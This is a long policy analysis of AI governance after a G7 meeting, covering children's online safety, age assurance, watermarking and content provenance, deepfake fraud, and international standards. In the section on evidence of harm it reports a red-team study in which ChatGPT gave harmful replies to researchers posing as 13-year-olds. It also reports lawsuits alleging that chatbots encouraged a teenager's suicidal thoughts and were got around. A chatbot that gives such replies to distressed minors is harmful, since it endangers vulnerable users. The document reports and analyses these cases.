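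Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer much of this protection without the cost of training from scratch. A government can keep a copy on its own machines and train it further on local text. Sarvam M was a model of this kind. Its low score counts somewhat against the approach, although it was also older and smaller than its successors. Sarvam now also earns money from other developers' open models through a service called Token Factory. Critics complained that this strayed from the company's aim of building Indian models. Kumar answered that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country and want fast responses, which global providers do not always offer.

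For most poorer countries, adapting an open model is probably the best use of limited money, especially if neighbours with a common language share the work of collecting text and testing the results. Training from scratch makes more sense for India, which has the engineers and a market of 1.4 billion people, and learns how to build larger models in the process. Adapting open models depends on developers continuing to release good ones, and many of the best are Chinese, which will worry some governments more than others. It also does little for the cyber defence Modi had in mind when he asked for frontier models. Neither Sarvam's models nor an adapted open model could yet do what Mythos does, so India kept negotiating for access while paying for its own models.

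## Protecting children from AI harms

Modi's remarks on children lacked specific measures. Such measures appear in the principles that G7 digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026 and in the G7 leaders' call on minors, which India supported on the day of the speech.

### The ministers' principles

France had already worked on the subject with India. At the New Delhi summit in February, French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff joined an Indian official and others for a session on AI and children, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). India was also among the countries invited to the Paris meeting in May, according to the *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But the seven principles are in the name of the G7 ministers alone.

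The ministers began the G7 principles with age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. They recommend it for keeping minors away from products that are illegal for them, such as pornography and alcohol, and for other services that "pose risks for minors". They say companies should use the least invasive means and allow for parental consent when needed. They named no minimum age. Le Hénanff spoke afterwards of "age verification", which suggests checking identity documents, but the principles would also allow companies to estimate age from a photograph.

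The ministers want default settings that keep minors' accounts private, hide their location and stop people from contacting them without consent. Recommendation systems, which choose what a user sees next, "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". The ministers also want to prevent people from making or distributing child sexual abuse material, including AI-made images, and they encourage companies to endorse a set of voluntary principles from 2020. The ministers' remaining principles cover parental controls, education, risk assessment and cooperation with researchers.

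In the declaration, the ministers only "call on" companies to put the principles into practice, and they note that each jurisdiction may do so in its own way. Le Hénanff's claim that it would leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working", reported in CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*, is therefore too strong. In *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* (2026), UNICEF, the UN children's agency, called the agreement a landmark but asked for "concrete obligations" on companies, with timelines and accountability. It also urged the members to publish their "agreed implementation plan", since the principles do not contain one.

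The sentence about attention is probably the most demanding in the document. Warren (2026), in *Gen Z and Gen AI*, points out that it conflicts with the companies' goal of capturing and holding attention. A company that earns more when a teenager stays longer has good reason to interpret the sentence loosely.

### The leaders' call, clause by clause

The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) omits that sentence. It says that features that maximise attention "have raised concerns", and it asks for recommendation systems that favour age-appropriate content. It also welcomes the ministers' principles as a whole, which include the sentence, but a company reading only the leaders' text would not find it.

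| Subject | What the leaders wrote | Room left to governments and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Platforms should be safe-by-design, "including by default settings" | No list of settings |
| Parental controls | Parents should have easy-to-use tools and information | No minimum features |
| Age assurance | Companies should develop "effective and innovative" methods that preserve privacy | "National circumstances" and legal frameworks |
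| Conversational AI | It is "important" that providers apply protective defaults, parental controls and age assurance | "In a timely manner", with no date |
| Sexual abuse material | Leaders are "strongly committed" to prohibiting it; companies "must" detect and remove it | "National circumstances" and legal frameworks |
| Extremism and recruitment by criminals | Companies should adopt safeguards and work with the police | "Appropriate" safeguards |
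| Methods of assessment | Policymaking "benefits from" common standards | No promise to write or use any |
| Review | Ministers should meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026 | No criteria and no duty to publish |

Like other G7 statements, the call is not legally binding. Its strongest wording is the "must" on detecting and removing abuse material, but a platform that ignored it would be subject only to existing national law.

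The phrase "national circumstances" appears twice. In the clause on age assurance, it lets one country require checks at login while another leaves the matter to parents. Its use in the clause on sexual abuse material is more surprising, since the leaders call the prohibition "non-negotiable" in the same paragraph. It is probably there because national laws differ on images that show no real child. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on such images in 2002, although obscenity law can still apply to them. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing AI-made obscene images of children but allowed charges of producing and distributing them to proceed. Since 2019, India's law on sexual offences against children has covered computer-generated images that look like a real child.

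The clause on conversational AI goes further than the principles, where the ministers discussed chatbots as a risk but did not devote a principle to them. But it asks for the same three tools as the rest of the call, and those tools were designed mainly for social media. A parental control that blocks strangers does little when the risk is the chatbot's own replies. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a time limit or a private account would not necessarily fix.

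That is also why the clause on assessment could matter a good deal if somebody acted on it. Two laboratories can test whether a chatbot responds safely to a distressed 14-year-old and reach opposite results because one sent a single message and the other kept talking for three hours. A common method would have to specify the length of the conversation, the tester's claimed age and what counts as a safe reply.

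### The review due by the end of 2026

The ministers met again online on 20 October. The agenda covered AI security and the protection of minors, and the five partner countries, including India, joined only for the discussion of minors, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on official documents. France issued a chair's statement on AI security but none on minors. It proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on online risks to young people, and the governments agreed to keep discussing how to launch it.

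The ministers have met, as the leaders asked, but they do not appear to have published an assessment of progress by early December. They would have had little to measure progress against, because the principles contain no targets and the leaders did not ask companies to report what they had changed.

France has made faster progress outside the G7. In July it launched a coalition on children's rights and AI with Spain and Kenya, in which 18 states aim for AI systems that are safe for children. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists Brazil, Kenya and South Korea among the members, but not India or Egypt. India's absence is a little odd because Modi had called children's safety "extremely important" three weeks earlier, but the Indian government may simply have seen no need for another forum.

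France presented a charter for companies at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November. OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to it, according to Loupia's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (2026). Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) contains common principles, a commitment to independent research and an annex on evaluating systems and communicating the results. Dozens of countries signed a declaration on the same day, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The charter's research programme is closer to the common assessment methods in the leaders' call than anything the ministers have announced.

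OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* proposes creating an international institute for youth AI safety or giving an existing national one a global mandate. Shared evidence from its research would help smaller countries that cannot run their own tests. But the institute would need access to AI companies' data without depending on their money, and OpenAI's main example of existing work is an institute that the OpenAI Foundation supports.

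### Evidence of harm

The most clearly documented harm is AI-made sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65% in the most severe category under British law. The count depends on where analysts looked and what people reported, so it does not estimate the total in circulation. Still, a rise this large is hard to explain by better searching alone, especially since video generators improved greatly during the year.

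American figures are larger and much harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from technology companies, counted 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024, about 440,000 in the first half of 2025, and more than a million in all of 2025. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after checking data it had collected for training AI against known abuse images. Most of Amazon's reports therefore probably concern older photographs of real children rather than new images made with AI.

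UNICEF surveyed households in 11 countries with Interpol and the campaign network ECPAT. It estimated in February 2026 that images of at least 1.2 million children there had been turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this had happened to one child in 25. The true number could well be higher, because some children will not know that such an image of them exists and others will not tell an interviewer.

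Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots as companions depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. About a third had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026, 12% of American teenagers said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 54% for help with schoolwork.

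Paris Peace Forum (2026) states that nearly three in four American teenagers use AI "for advice, emotional support, or to ask sensitive questions". This looks like a loose version of the 72% figure, which includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity. McBain and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025 that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, which is close to Pew's lower figure. Of those who had, 93% found the advice helpful. This is a reason for caution about banning such use, though advice can feel helpful without being good.

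In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce harmful replies, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary conversations, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. The test does show that a child could easily get around the safeguards of the time.

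In one of the worst cases described in the lawsuits, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and allowed claims that the product was defective to proceed. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot's design had caused the deaths.

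The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one ended the conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. If both accounts are accurate, the software could detect the danger and give standard advice, but nothing in the product made a person step in.

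These cases are much better evidence of particular design failures than of how often chatbots contribute to a death. They cannot establish that frequency because existing distress may lead teenagers to use a chatbot, and plaintiffs choose which messages to include in their complaints. A company can correct a design failure without waiting for population statistics.

### Evidence of benefits in learning

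Modi's claim that AI can adapt lessons to each child has some experimental support. In 2024, World Bank researchers randomly assigned secondary school students in Edo State, Nigeria, to a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, guided by teachers. De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025 that the students gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The control group did not get an equivalent programme without AI, so part of the gain may come from the extra lessons.

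In a Turkish experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, a chatbot's effect on learning depended on its design. Bastani and colleagues, writing in *PNAS* in 2025, gave some students an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 for practising mathematics. Others got a tutor version that, instead of answers, gave hints written with teachers' help. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than a control group that had never had one, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as the control group.

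The safeguards removed the harm but did not produce a measurable gain in that exam. The study also suggests that an age-based approach can miss this kind of harm. Both versions would have counted as age-appropriate, since neither contained anything unsuitable for a 16-year-old, but one left students worse at mathematics.

Larger-scale evidence may come from Estonia, which is introducing ChatGPT in its schools while OpenAI studies the effects with Stanford and Estonian researchers. Neither the Nigerian nor the Turkish study tested teaching in children's native languages, which Modi mentioned first. Such teaching is probably where AI could help many Indian children most, because a good human tutor in their language may not be available.

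### How age assurance works

The most reliable way to check someone's age is to read it from an identity document and compare a live photograph with the one on the document. This works badly for people without documents, and most 13-year-olds have no driving licence. Facial estimation needs only a photograph, which a model trained on many faces of known age uses to estimate the person's age. A company can also infer age from behaviour, such as what a user discusses and when they are active. OpenAI began using this method for ChatGPT in January 2026. It applies stricter settings to accounts it thinks belong to minors, and adults can correct a mistake by verifying their age.

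Age estimates are least accurate close to the legal age limit, where enforcement most depends on them. An Australian government trial found that face scans could estimate a user's age to within 18 months in 85% of cases, the broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, one can calculate how many people of each age would pass.

| True age | Pass if the estimate must be at least 16 | Pass if the estimate must be at least 18 |
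|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 1% | Almost none |
| 14½ | 7% | Almost none |
| 15½ | 32% | 1% |
| 16½ | 68% | 7% |
| 17½ | 93% | 32% |
| 18½ | 99% | 68% |

If the legal limit is 16, a company that admits everyone with an estimated age of 16 or over lets in about a third of children aged fifteen and a half. Raising the threshold to 18 keeps out nearly all of them, but also turns away 93% of those aged sixteen and a half, who are entitled to use the service and must then prove their age another way. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors vary with lighting, cameras and the people in the training data. The US standards agency NIST found in 2024 that estimates were almost always less accurate for women's faces than for men's.

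The fallback is usually an identity document, which creates most of the privacy risk. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a customer service contractor. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal against a decision about their age. Attackers would have found far fewer documents at a company that deletes them at once.

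A better arrangement is for a bank or government agency that already knows a person's age to give their phone a signed token that states only "over 16". The website checks the signature and receives no other information, and the issuer doesn't learn which website the person is visiting. The European Commission has been testing such an app. This approach would satisfy the ministers' request for the least invasive means, though it can't stop a teenager from borrowing an older brother's phone.

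### Safer design or age limits

Most children's rights groups would rather make companies change their products than keep children off them. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the 'Child safety online' report* (2026), more than 140 organisations and experts ask the EU for mandatory norms for every service accessible to minors, including bans or age limits on features known to be high-risk. They want providers to prove that their services are safe, and accept restrictions on access only if these are proportionate and respect children's rights. On this view, keeping children off a harmful service until they are 16 only delays their exposure to it.

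Supporters of age limits answer that governments have asked for safer design for years and have mostly received parental controls that few parents use. They add that a ban is easier to understand and solves a problem that individual families can't. A 13-year-old who gives up social media alone loses touch with her friends, but she doesn't if her whole class gives it up too. Warren notes that some G7 members have turned to social media bans because companies carried out voluntary safeguards poorly.

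The first large test is in Australia, where ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps since 10 December 2025 to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

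That number overstates the ban's effect. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the figure must include many duplicate or abandoned accounts, and it leaves out children who opened new ones. At the end of March the regulator reported that many under-16s still had accounts and said it was investigating several of the largest platforms. The rule had clearly made companies act, which voluntary principles had not, but many children were getting around it. It will take longer to establish whether children who left the platforms are sleeping better or feeling less anxious, and researchers will have to separate the effect of the ban from everything else that changed in the same years.

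The Australian ban does not cover ordinary chatbots. Since March 2026 a separate industry code has required companion chatbots to check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations or content that promotes self-harm. Character.AI went further on its own in November 2025, ending open-ended chats for under-18s after the lawsuits began. Macron appears to favour narrower limits like the code's, which apply to particular uses rather than a whole service. He told the newspaper *Les Échos* that "certain uses" of AI should be banned if they put children at risk, Loupia reports.

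For chatbots, restricting features makes more sense than a general ban. The same program may help a teenager with algebra and later discuss suicide, and a teenager barred from the well-known services could easily find one with fewer safeguards. The case for an age limit is strongest for products built to simulate romance or friendship, because their main feature creates the risk. Either approach needs some age assurance unless the company applies the protective settings to everyone. Adults would resist some of those settings but would hardly notice others, such as an alert to a human reviewer when a user seems suicidal.

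### India's own rules

India's 2023 data protection act imposes stricter duties than anything in the leaders' call. It treats everyone under 18 as a child. A company must get verifiable consent from a parent before processing a child's data. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour, target advertising at them, or process their data in ways likely to harm their well-being. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 2 billion rupees, a little over $20 million.

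But the duties were not yet in force when Modi called at Évian for safety "from the very beginning." The government had published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and given companies 18 months to comply, so India's duties on children's data were due to start in May 2027, eleven months after he spoke.

Under the rules, a company can confirm that a parent is an adult from identity details it already holds, from details the parent provides, or from a token issued by an authorised body, for example through the state's DigiLocker service. The rules give much less detail on how a company should find out that a user is a child. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date may never trigger the request for parental consent.

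The ban on monitoring could also hinder the benefits Modi described. An AI tutor has to record a child's mistakes to adapt to her, which closely resembles behavioural monitoring. Schools have an exemption for their educational activities, but a company that sells a tutoring app directly to families may not qualify. The ban could also hinder safety systems, since those that flagged Adam Raine's messages worked by monitoring what he wrote. The rules allow some processing to keep harmful information from children, and the regulator will have to decide how much processing to allow.

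The act governs data, so it offers little help to a parent whose son received dangerous advice from a chatbot. Indian law does not specifically require chatbot companies to test their products with minors in mind, set protective defaults or respond to signs of self-harm. The 2025 guidelines leave such measures voluntary. India's criminal law is stronger on sexual abuse imagery, and rules on labelling AI-made content apply to some deepfakes of children.

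Indian politicians have shown more interest in age limits, mostly for social media. The government's Economic Survey recommended age-based restrictions in January 2026, and the next month Macron publicly urged Modi in New Delhi to join the countries introducing them. IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said the government was discussing restrictions with platforms. In March the chief minister of the state of Karnataka announced a ban for under-16s, and Andhra Pradesh planned one for under-13s. It is doubtful whether states can enforce such bans, because India's constitution gives the regulation of communications to the national parliament.

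A national limit would be hard to apply to children who borrow phones, a problem Australia mostly doesn't have. The education survey ASER found in 2024 that only 27% of 14-year-olds in rural India who could use a smartphone owned one. The rest borrow a phone, usually a family member's, so a check of the account holder's age would find an adult.

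## Labelling AI-made content and fighting deepfakes

At Évian, Modi named two tools against deepfakes, digital watermarking and content authentication. Both provide content provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from and whether AI made or changed it. India had made labels compulsory for much AI-made content four months before he spoke, and the EU was about to introduce its own requirements.

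### How a watermark works

A digital watermark is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect but people cannot notice. Google's version, SynthID, is probably the most widely used. By May 2026, Google had put it into more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026).

Google marks an image just after the model has made it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google DeepMind trains together. An encoder makes tiny changes to the picture, and a decoder scores any picture for those changes. Training improves the decoder's ability to separate marked pictures from unmarked ones, while limiting how much the encoder alters them. The engineers also crop, compress and recolour pictures between encoding and decoding, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives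 such changes. They then choose a threshold, and pictures that score at or above it are flagged as marked. A lower threshold catches more marked pictures but wrongly flags more unmarked ones.

A text watermark has to be added while the model is writing, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between them, but with a watermark it uses a secret key combined with the preceding few words. Anthropic uses a version of the method that Google DeepMind published for SynthID in 2024.

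In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate words for each choice. The key gives each word a 0 or a 1, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key, and the model writes the word with the higher number. Over 100 such choices, marked text averages 75 ones, because the model writes a 0 only when both candidates are 0. A human author, who does not know the key, averages 50 and would reach 75 less than once in a million texts. Over eight choices, marked text averages six ones, but a human author gets six or more about one time in seven. Detection therefore needs a fairly long passage. It also works poorly on computer code and factual statements, where there is often only one right word.

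A detected watermark shows that a particular company's system probably helped produce the content, not that the content is false. If Claude translates a minister's genuine speech, the translation has a full watermark, because Claude chose every word. Anthropic's key can't detect text from another company's model.

### How signed metadata works

The main standard for content authentication comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google and OpenAI. A camera, editing program or AI system that follows the standard attaches a record to each file. According to The Washington Post, the record can include the camera model, the editing software or the AI system that generated the file.

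The program also calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed entry, so the file keeps a history of its edits. If they use a program that doesn't support C2PA, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

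The Post calls this metadata "tamperproof", but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since anyone can remove the whole record. It also often disappears by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI therefore combines C2PA metadata in its images with SynthID, a watermark that contains less information but is more likely to survive.

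A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. A photograph of a staged riot, or an old photograph with a false caption, can have valid credentials.

### Why a missing mark proves little

A picture without a mark may still be AI-made, because some AI models don't add one. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that the makers of many image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, and people who run an open model on their own computer may be able to leave out the marking step. Content from a company that marks its output may also lack a detectable mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase, very short passages and, for several older models, unusual settings as possible causes. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds no mark,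 the result is inconclusive.

Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that these tools create false confidence in content marked as genuine. Labels could also create false confidence in unmarked content, because people who get used to seeing them on AI-made pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. This is a good reason to teach people what a missing label means, but a weak reason to have no labels, because a mark that is present can still settle a dispute.

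In July 2026, Google's SynthID watermark exposed a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell that circulated while he was out of public view after going to hospital. People had shared screenshots of the image on several platforms, but the watermark was still detectable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

### How well marks and labels survive

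The best figures on durability come from Google itself. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common changes, such as compression, rotation and filters, to 10,000 photographs. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the most severe changes. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of the changes varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. The best competing system detected 91% and 83%. These tests cover everyday handling. Deliberate removal is harder to prevent, and the researchers write that perfect security is impossible.

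Detection software can fail even if a watermark survives. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found in July that when a user uploaded a second file in a conversation, Google's Gemini chatbot appeared to repeat its result for the first. Google said it had fixed this. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the company opened a separate SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October. Two weeks later, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. Wrongly labelling real images as AI-made is especially harmful because it helps people dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

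Far more AI labels go missing because platforms don't show them than because compression removes them. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was AI-made, in a notice that was hard to find. That autumn Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%).

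Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved. Some failures began with the generators. Meta, which owns Instagram and sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding the metadata to content from its own AI tool. But the technology works when both the generator and the platform use it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

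Platforms may also have a commercial reason to hold back on labelling. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at thirteen companies with generative AI tools. Indicator reports that seven appeared to have none. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

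### What detector errors do at scale

Some detectors use a picture's appearance or a text's style, rather than a mark, to estimate whether AI made it. Gowal and colleagues consider this method generally less reliable, but it is the only option for unmarked content.

When AI-made content is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose 1% of a million images are AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 AI-made images but wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right. The table compares this detector with two other hypothetical ones on the same million images.

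| Detector | AI-made images flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| Finds a watermark that half of the AI-made images have, wrongly flags 0.1% | About 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms therefore matters more here than catching the last 10% of fakes. The third detector misses about 5,000 AI-made images because they have no watermark. A platform that automatically removed everything the first detector flagged would delete more genuine pictures than fakes. The first detector would still be useful for choosing which pictures a person should check, because it narrows a million images to 18,900.

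### India's rules on synthetic content

MeitY, India's IT ministry, announced its rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover what the ministry calls synthetically generated information, meaning audio, images and video made or changed with AI or other algorithms to look real. The definition does not include ordinary text. Routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses are exempt, according to Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. Singh presents the removal deadlines as proposals, but they had been in force since February.

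Permitted synthetic content must have a prominent label and, where possible, permanent metadata or a unique identifier. A draft from October 2025 would have required visual labels to cover 10% of the image, but the ministry dropped that. According to Khaitan & Co, large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer. The legal news site Bar and Bench reports that all platforms must remind users of the rules every three months.

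A platform has three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a valid notice from a court or the government. For complaints about nudity or impersonation, it has two hours, down from 24. These limits apply to all unlawful content, not only AI-made posts, according to *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*. A platform that fails to comply may lose its legal immunity for what users post.

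Singh reports fears that platforms will rely on automated systems and remove parody, satire and political commentary. This risk is greatest under the two-hour limit, because the platform itself must decide whether an impersonation complaint is justified, perhaps with a detector no better than the first one in the table. Under the three-hour limit the authorities have already decided, so the danger is that they are wrong and the user has almost no time to object. The rules now require the authorities to give reasons in their notices, which helps users challenge a removal afterwards but doesn't keep the post online.

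The government sends such notices through a central portal called SAHYOG. The social media company X challenged the portal as a form of censorship, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

Another complaint is that the rules are hard to carry out. The law firm Obhan Mason noted that companies had barely ten days to rebuild their moderation systems. The costs will fall hardest on small platforms, which cannot easily keep moderators on duty all night. The duty to verify users' answers may be the hardest to fulfil, since it covers unmarked content, and a missing mark does not show whether AI made it.

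The Indian government is funding research on detecting deepfakes and had approved 13 projects by July 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). One of them, at IIT Kharagpur, aims to recognise fake voices in real time.

### The EU's duties

India's rules work mainly through platforms, while the EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that make generative AI and on those that publish its output. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark AI-made output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that on the same day, a ban took effect on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

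| | India | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Platforms | AI providers, and organisations that publish deepfakes |
| Visible label | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest |
| Hidden marks | Metadata or an identifier, where possible | Machine-readable marks, including in text |
| Time limit for removal | Two or three hours | None |
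| Penalty | Possible loss of immunity | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The duty to label text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A newspaper that properly edits an AI-written article can therefore publish it without a label.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code asks for both signed metadata and a watermark on most content, and for a watermark in any free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), according to the marketing news site PPC Land. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. All of these except Microsoft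 had sent an executive to the lunch at Évian, where Modi asked governments only to encourage such tools.

The European rules already affect people in India. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marks to one region. In October, OpenAI announced text marking only for the EU. India's rules don't cover text, so OpenAI has no legal reason to extend the marking there.

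### Fraud that labels cannot stop

Labels help least against fraud, which Modi's third proposal also covered. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who seemed to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. All were deepfakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters. Someone on a live call has no file to upload to a detector, and criminals can choose tools that add no marks. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would have protected the company better than a watermark.

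After a victim sends the money, recovering it depends mostly on how quickly police and banks in different countries can contact each other. In March 2025 fraudsters used the same trick on a finance director in Singapore, who transferred $499,000 and became suspicious when they asked for more. Singapore's anti-scam centre contacted its counterpart in Hong Kong, where most of the money had gone, and within days they stopped the full amount.

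Such cooperation works whether or not the criminals used AI. In July 2024 another company in Singapore sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste after receiving a fraudulent email. Police used Interpol's stop-payment system, and the authorities in Timor-Leste held back $39 million of it.

India has a domestic version, a telephone helpline that connects fraud victims with the police and banks so they can freeze payments. It saved about 55 billion rupees between its launch in 2021 and mid-2025, while reported losses to cyber fraud in 2024 alone were about 228 billion rupees. Part of the difficulty is that many of the gangs work from compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where Indian police cannot make arrests.

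Platforms can act against these gangs without judging whether a particular video is fake. WhatsApp said it had closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. A company can recognise such accounts by their behaviour, such as sending the same investment offer to thousands of strangers. But neither WhatsApp nor a victim's bank has both the messages and the payment records, so each may miss a fraud that would be obvious from the two together. Sharing this information faster would help, but it would also give the police more access to private data, so it needs legal limits.

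The G7 already has part of a system for faster police cooperation. Since 1997 it has run a network of police contacts who are available at all hours and can ask one another to preserve electronic evidence before a company deletes it. India belongs to the network through its Central Bureau of Investigation. Adding a way to freeze suspicious payments would give Modi's proposal a practical form, and would probably help victims of deepfake fraud more than better watermarks would.

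## Common AI standards, tests and regulatory sandboxes

Modi's first two proposals, for safe-by-design systems and for common standards, tests and sandboxes, are meant to prevent harm before a product reaches many users, whereas police cooperation helps mainly after a fraud has happened. He cited civil aviation and maritime transport as models. In both, nearly every country follows the same basic rules, although the agencies that write those rules have almost no power to punish anyone.

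### How aviation and shipping enforce their rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and sets aviation standards, including those for runway lights and pilots' licences. A council of 36 states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote, typically about two years after they are first proposed. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must file a difference, which tells ICAO how the state's own rules differ so that airlines and other governments can allow for it. States benefit from meeting the minimum standards because every other member must then accept their aircraft certificates and pilots' licences.

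ICAO can't fine a government, but since 1999 it has audited whether each one has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its airlines. Other countries impose the penalties. In January 2014 the US aviation regulator, which makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards, downgraded India's safety rating, partly because India had too few qualified inspectors. Indian airlines could keep their flights to the United States but not add new ones. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015.

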